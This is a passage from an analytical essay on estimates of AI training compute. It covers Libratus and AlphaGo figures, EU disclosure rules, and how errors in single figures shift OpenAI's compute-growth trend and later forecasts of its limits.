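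Communications of the ACM describes the 25 million core-hours as computation "both during play and at night". If that meant the match alone, the figure would fail the ceiling test, because Bridges could supply at most 17.5 million core-hours in 20 days. Its peak speed was 1.35 petaFLOP/s, which implies at most 36,000 cores at about 37 billion FLOP/s per core, typical of server processors at the time.

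The figure must therefore include work from before the match. If that earlier work took 15 million core-hours, the other 10 million would have required about 21,000 cores running throughout the match, twice the average for the two months before it. This is possible but unlikely on a machine shared with other researchers. More likely, the 25 million includes trial runs or other work that the smaller totals leave out.

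The smaller totals also don't separate trial runs from the calculation of the final blueprint. Under the definition used for neural networks, only the final calculation is training compute, and it may have taken far less than 15 million core-hours. This also affects the comparison with Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm's 2019 program for six-player poker. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center reports that Pluribus used 12,400 core-hours over eight days, about 1,200 times less than Libratus. The Pluribus figure seems to cover a single training run, while the Libratus figure may cover a whole project.

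Converting core-hours to FLOP gives only an upper limit. At peak speed, 15 million core-hours come to

15 × 10^6 × 3,600 seconds × 37 × 10^9 FLOP/s ≈ 2.0 × 10^21 FLOP,

or 1 per cent of AlphaGo Zero's total. The real number is lower, probably by a lot, because a poker program of this kind spends much of its time looking up and updating stored values. Brown and Sandholm's main text doesn't give the number of simulated games, so an operation count isn't possible. Core-hours are the better unit to record.

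The results of both investigations fit into a few lines:

| Quantity | Best value | Range | Reason for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2015), training | 8 × 10^19 FLOP | 5 × 10^19 to 2 × 10^20 | game length and utilization are uncertain |
| AlphaGo (2016), playing Lee Sedol | 48 TPUs | none | DeepMind reported it |
| Libratus, before the match | 15 million core-hours | 15 to 19 million | the computing centre gives two totals |
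| Libratus, whole project | 25 million core-hours | 19 to 25 million | it is unclear what the total includes |
| Libratus, final blueprint | unknown | below 19 million core-hours | no total separates it from trial runs |

### What developers disclose now

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The law counts cumulative compute, including the compute used to generate synthetic training data. The Commission's 2025 guidelines accept estimates based on either operation counts or hardware. None of the outsiders' figures for 2017 systems could reliably meet the Commission's 30 per cent standard, since even the four estimates for the Transformer (Big) differ by far more than that.

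These rules do little for outsiders, however, because developers have to document their estimates for regulators but don't have to publish them. The rules also wouldn't have applied to the systems of 2017. The guidelines use 10^23 FLOP as a rough lower limit for a general-purpose model. Of the well-known systems from that time, only AlphaGo Zero was above it, and it isn't general-purpose because it only plays Go.

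Voluntary disclosure is getting worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, and training compute was among the topics companies were least open about. The two averages aren't fully comparable because the 2025 edition used new criteria and included more secretive companies. But Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, which were in both editions, all lost more than ten points. xAI, which developed Grok 4, scored 14.

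AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, was one of the most open companies in the index, but it stopped disclosing its compute. In 2024 it had reported 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP, 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours and 2 to 300 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. The compute and energy figures are consistent with each other. They imply 2.2 to 2.9 × 10^11 FLOP per joule, or 28 to 37 per cent of what NVIDIA's A100 chip could achieve at its peak speed and rated power, which is a normal utilization if the company used A100s. The emissions range is too wide to be a useful check.

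In *Hugging Carbon*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026) show one way to record how reliable an estimate is when models have missing data. They sorted 5,227 popular open models by how much their developers disclosed, and filled the gaps using patterns from the best-documented ones. They estimate total training emissions at 60,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, give or take 24,000.

Their formula, though, assumes that a chip running at a third of its peak speed draws a third of its rated power. It multiplies the chip's power by its utilization and divides the training time by the same number, so utilization cancels out. Patterson and colleagues measured 296 watts for a P100 running at about a third of its half-precision peak, including its share of the computer's power. The chip's rated power is 300 watts. The formula therefore underestimates energy use unless the allowance for restarts and other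 delays makes up the difference.

Swiss universities released Apertus, a family of open language models, in 2025, along with the script its developers used to count operations. Anyone can therefore check whether they counted the backward pass or treated a multiply-add as one operation. The largest version has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, for which the rule of six gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Someone who gets a very different result can look through the script for the reason.

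Practices like these would have prevented many of the errors about 2017 systems. If DeepMind had reported a compute total, nobody would have had to guess how many machines played AlphaGo Zero's training games. A total from Google would have replaced OpenAI's guess that the production translation system processed 32 times as much data. A counting script would have shown how many multiply-adds each layer took and how many parameters of a mixture-of-experts model were active for each word.

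Even when researchers disclose their hardware, people can attach a correct number to the wrong thing. Silver, Huang and colleagues stated how many GPUs they used for training, for playing Fan Hui and for the hardware test, but The Economist still printed the number from the test as the hardware that was playing Lee Sedol.

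## How errors in single figures change trend lines and forecasts

Forecasters usually care more about how fast compute is growing than about any one system. In 2018 OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, and had grown 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. If it had doubled about every two years, as the number of transistors on a chip does under Moore's law, it would have grown only sevenfold.

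The first version of OpenAI's analysis had slightly different numbers: a doubling time of 3.5 months, and a 12-fold increase if compute had followed an 18-month Moore's law. AI Impacts copied these numbers, noting that it hadn't verified the calculations. Carey's forecast uses 3.5 months and most later work uses 3.4, but the difference hardly matters because both mean that compute grows about elevenfold a year.

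### One wrong figure at the end of the line

Two systems are enough for a rough doubling time:

doubling time = months between them ÷ log₂(ratio of their compute)

AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero are about 61 months apart. By Carey's reading of the chart, AlphaGo Zero used 320,000 times as much compute, which is 18.3 doublings (log₂ 320,000). The doubling time is then 61 ÷ 18.3 ≈ 3.3 months.

If the figure for AlphaGo Zero is three times too high, the real increase was 1.6 doublings smaller, and the doubling time becomes 61 ÷ 16.7 ≈ 3.7 months. The table repeats this calculation for other errors. Its last column shows how long compute, growing at the resulting rate, would take to rise from AlphaGo Zero's level to 7 million petaflop/s-days, Carey's median for simulating a human brain through childhood.

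| Error in AlphaGo Zero's figure | Doubling time | Time to 7 million petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3.3 months | 3.3 years |
| 3 times too high | 3.7 months | 4.1 years |
| 3 times too low | 3.1 months | 2.6 years |
| 1,000 times too high | 7.3 months | 13.3 years |
| 1,000 times too low | 2.2 months | 4 months |

An error within OpenAI's stated accuracy of a factor of two to three changes the doubling time by about a tenth. The forecast changes more, because the error affects both the growth rate and the starting point. Mistaking the four TPUs AlphaGo Zero used to play matches for its training hardware would give an estimate of 2.1 × 10^20 FLOP and a doubling time of 7.0 months.

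An error in the last figure affects the trend less when the line is fitted to all the points than when it is drawn through only the first and last. OpenAI's chart has 15 systems. If they were evenly spaced in time and lay exactly on the line, an error in the last one would have only 35 per cent as much effect on the slope as in the two-point calculation. Correcting a thousandfold overestimate would then lengthen the doubling time from 3.3 months to 4.1, instead of to 7.3.

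Errors that affect several systems can change the trend more. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are the last two points on the chart, and if both were a thousand times too high, the corrected doubling time in this example would be 5.2 months. An error that changes every system's total by the same factor doesn't affect the slope. If OpenAI had counted each multiply-add as one operation, all its totals would be half as large, but the doubling time would still be 3.4 months.

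### Why errors matter more over short periods

A factor-of-two error matters little over 18 doublings, but it can change the conclusion when compute has only doubled about once. This was the case when Lyzhov (2021) argued, in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, that OpenAI's trend had ended at about the time OpenAI published it. The compute used in the largest training runs had doubled around ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once in the next three years. An experiment that kept up with the trend would have needed roughly 100 times as much compute as GPT-3 and cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

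GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. This is 1.9 times OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero but slightly less than Epoch AI's estimate of 3.4 × 10^23, so it isn't clear that the compute record rose between October 2017 and May 2020. Lyzhov's conclusion holds either way, because compute would have grown nearly 600-fold in that time if it had doubled every 3.4 months.

A larger error could have reversed the conclusion. An earlier estimate on LessWrong put the training compute of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II, at 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. OpenAI's trend, starting from AlphaGo Zero, would have reached that amount around the end of 2018, shortly before DeepMind announced AlphaStar, so the trend seemed roughly on track.

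That estimate assumed 600 agents, each training on 16 TPUs for 14 days. Lyzhov thought this was a misreading of DeepMind's announcement, in which the 14 days seemed to cover the whole group, with new agents branching off from older ones. Using DeepMind's later paper, Lyzhov counted 12 agents on 32 TPUs for 44 days and got 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP. A reader then pointed out that Lyzhov had confused TPU chips with boards, and lowered the figure to 6 × 10^22. The first estimate is 40 times the last, enough to move AlphaStar from below AlphaGo Zero to a huge new record for compute.

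### Which systems belong on the chart

Sevilla and colleagues found a much longer doubling time than OpenAI, 5.7 months for 2012 to 2022. To find out why, they also analysed their data for roughly the period OpenAI had covered, from AlexNet to AlphaZero. Using 31 models where OpenAI had used 15, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, so their data support OpenAI's result for those years. The 5.7-month figure differs from OpenAI's mainly because it covers a different period and a different choice of systems.

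Sevilla and colleagues think there may have been two trends, and they fit a separate line to what they call large-scale models. These are systems that a few companies trained from late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, and that used far more compute than the rest.

| Systems | Period | Doubling time in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 well-known systems | 2012 to 2018 | 3.4 | OpenAI |
| all 31 models | 2012 to 2017 | 3.7 | Sevilla and colleagues |
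| 24 models, without the large-scale ones | 2012 to 2017 | 4.5 | Sevilla and colleagues |
| 7 large-scale models | 2015 to 2017 | 3.0 | Sevilla and colleagues |
| all models | end of 2017 to early 2022 | 4.5 | Sevilla and colleagues |
| all models | 2012 to early 2022 | 5.7 | Sevilla and colleagues |
| 16 large-scale models | late 2015 to early 2022 | 9.9 | Sevilla and colleagues |

For 2012 to 2017, leaving out seven of the 31 models lengthens the doubling time from 3.7 to 4.5 months, a bigger change than a threefold error in AlphaGo Zero's figure causes, even in the two-point calculation. Over longer periods, the doubling time ranges from 3.4 to almost 10 months, depending on which systems and dates are chosen.

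For all models taken together, compute doubled every 3.7 months before AlphaZero and every 4.5 months after it, but only every 5.7 months over the whole period. Growth over the whole period is slower than in either part because the two trend lines don't meet. The earlier line ends at about 10^21 FLOP, and the later one starts at 5 × 10^19, twenty times lower. DeepMind's game-playing systems had raised the end of the earlier line, and most of the models that followed were much smaller.

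Sevilla and colleagues also tested the effect of errors in single figures. They repeated each fit 1,000 times on random samples of their data, multiplying every compute figure by a random number between a half and two. For 2012 to 2022, 95 per cent of the resulting doubling times were between 4.9 and 6.7 months. Part of this spread comes from the sampling, so the errors alone matter less than the range suggests. The test covers only errors that are independent of one another.

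The division into two trends is less certain. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large-scale models by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that gave roughly the same selection. For 2016 to 2022, the doubling time for these models was 10.3 months with that threshold, and 10.7 and 11.6 months with two lower ones, so the choice of threshold isn't important. But they weren't confident that large-scale models are a separate category. They preferred to describe two trends partly because the single trend had failed to predict what happened after 2017.

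### AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero

Another possible explanation is that AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were exceptions, because DeepMind used far more compute on Go than anyone was using on other problems. If so, they made growth look too fast when they were the latest systems on the chart, and too slow once later systems were added.

This effect can be strong. Compute doubled every 5.1 months from AlexNet to Grok 4, but every 3.3 months from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero and every 8.0 months from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4.

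In an appendix, Sevilla and colleagues removed the two programs from the list of models that set a new compute record. Without them, records from 2016 to 2022 doubled every 7.5 months and lay close to a straight line, with the date accounting for 93 per cent of the variation, compared with 66 per cent when the programs were included. The appendix gives two different doubling times with the programs included, 8.5 months in a table and a year in the text. Removing them also raised the number of records from seven to nine, because later, smaller models then counted.

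Epoch AI repeated the test in 2024 with more data, using models that were among the ten largest when they came out. Compute grew 5.3-fold a year over the whole period from 2010, with or without the two AlphaGo programs. After about 2018, though, it grew 3.3-fold a year with them and 4.2-fold without them, giving doubling times of 7.0 and 5.8 months. Epoch AI wrote that the two programs "single-handedly warp the trend" and left them out of its preferred estimate, explaining that most of their compute went into generating game data, which makes them unusual examples of machine learning.

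Leaving AlphaGo Zero out of the trend line is reasonable, but a forecaster who did so in 2018 would have been discarding the largest training run in the world. It was much easier to see that AlphaGo Zero was an exception after several years had passed without anything much larger.

The definition of a leading model affects the estimated growth rate about as much. Epoch AI now uses a top ten, but previously used the threshold from Sevilla and colleagues. On the same data, the old definition gives growth of 3.7-fold a year since 2010, and the new one gives 5.3-fold.

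Epoch AI has given two figures for AlphaGo Zero that differ by a factor of about 500. One is 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The other, in a table of notable models with entries up to September 2025, is 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP. The table includes no explanation for the difference, but the lower figure probably leaves out the self-play games, because updating the network alone took about 6.3 × 10^20 FLOP.

Epoch AI's growth rate for notable models hardly depends on AlphaGo Zero's figure, because AlphaGo Zero is one of 428 models in the fit. A list of compute records would change completely. In that table, the record-holder at the end of 2017 is Google's translation system at 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP. That figure is itself probably at least 30 times too high, since it seems to include OpenAI's 32-fold allowance for extra data.

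### Carey's forecast

To estimate how long the trend could last, Carey started from a cost of $10 million for AlphaGo Zero and calculated when one experiment would cost $200 billion. That is 1 per cent of US GDP, about the share the Manhattan Project took at its peak. If compute became ten times cheaper every 4 to 12 years, experiments would reach that cost in five to six years. Companies would reach their limit, which Carey put at $20 billion, more than a year earlier. Much cheaper specialised chips could add three or four years, so the trend had at most 3.5 to 10 years left.

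Carey made a small mistake in combining the two rates. Costs would have grown tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years, not every 1.1 to 1.4, and reached $200 billion after 4.5 to 5.5 years. The starting cost was probably too high. Replacing $10 million with $4 million delays the date by five or six months, which roughly cancels the first correction. The growth rate of compute matters much more than either correction. If compute had grown fivefold a year, with everything else as Carey assumed, the cost of an experiment would have taken 7 to 10 years to reach $200 billion.

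The forecast of when compute would pass brain-related milestones depended on the same rate. Besides a simulated childhood, Carey considered simulating a brain for about 300 years, the time a person would need to play 2.5 million games of Go, after which AlphaGo Zero was superhuman. That simulation would take around 110 million petaflop/s-days. At OpenAI's rate, compute would have reached this amount in spring 2022, 14 months after the childhood milestone, but Grok 4 used only a nineteenth of it in 2025. Simulating the brain's evolution would take at least 3 × 10^21 petaflop/s-days, which Carey expected to remain out of reach for decades.

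Carey described the 3.5 to 10 years as an upper limit and said that the trend might stop sooner. But OpenAI's Greg Brockman told a congressional committee that OpenAI expected it to continue for another five years. At tenfold a year, compute would have grown 100,000-fold over those five years. The largest model that Epoch AI lists by mid-2023 is GPT-4, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 130 times OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero.

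### A training run that costs as much as the US economy produces

In a report also called *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), extended the trend to show that it couldn't last. They priced a petaflop/s-day at about $450 on Google's third-generation TPUs. If that price stayed the same, the largest training run would cost over $450 million by the end of 2021, as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023, and more than the US GDP by June 2026.

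Changing most of the inputs has little effect on this conclusion. If the compute a dollar buys doubled every four years, the GDP date would move only to November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, to May 2027. Lohn and Musser also assumed that the chips ran at peak speed, to keep their cost estimates low. That put the cost of GPT-3 at $1.65 million, though they thought $4.6 million was more accurate. Using the higher cost throughout would make the date five months earlier.

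The starting point matters more. The projection's line was at 20,000 petaflop/s-days when GPT-3 came out, but GPT-3 took 3,600. Extending the line back at 3.4 months per doubling gives about 34 petaflop/s-days for October 2017, when AlphaGo Zero was published, but AlphaGo Zero used 1,860. A line through AlphaGo Zero would have reached every cost in the projection about a year and a half earlier.

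Lohn and Musser also write that compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, more or less uninterrupted, from AlexNet to GPT-3. But by their own numbers, compute grew 600,000-fold in those 92 months, which is a doubling time of 4.8 months. They were extrapolating a rate that the largest models no longer followed.

They were right that the trend had to break, and they suspected that it already had. Their trend line puts the cost of a single training run at about $1.1 trillion by March 2025. The leading AI supercomputer then, xAI's Colossus, had hardware worth $7 billion, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). That is the purchase price of the whole machine, which can do many training runs.

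### Growth since 2020

Compute has kept growing fast, but at less than half the yearly multiple OpenAI found. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90 per cent range is four- to sixfold a year, or doubling times of 6.0 to 4.6 months. For all notable models since 2010, Pilz and colleagues estimate 4.1-fold a year, while Epoch AI gives 4.4-fold in the text beside its table of models and 4.7-fold in the regression results on the same page.

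Extending OpenAI's growth rate from AlphaGo Zero to July 2025 gives about 2.6 × 10^31 FLOP, some 50,000 times what Grok 4 used. The forecast failed because growth slowed, and no plausible error in AlphaGo Zero's figure is large enough to explain the gap.

Costs have also risen much more slowly than CSET's trend line, which implied an increase of more than elevenfold a year. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a range of 2.0 to 3.1. Epoch AI now puts the growth at 3.5-fold a year.

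Part of the current fivefold yearly growth in training compute comes from longer training runs, which may soon reach a limit. The performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew only 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training times have grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. Leading models would reach that limit around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer, compute growth would fall to about 3.6-fold a year, unless developers added chips faster.

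Mistakes in a published growth rate do more harm than mistakes in a single system's figure, because they compound every year. The website Tech Jack Solutions reported in 2026 that compute for leading models had grown "approximately 44 times per year" between 2023 and 2026. This may be a misplaced decimal point, since 4.4 is one of Epoch AI's published rates. Growth of 44 times per year would multiply compute by about 85,000 over three years. Starting from GPT-4, that would mean a training run of 1.8 × 10^30 FLOP in 2026, about 3,600 times the largest known.
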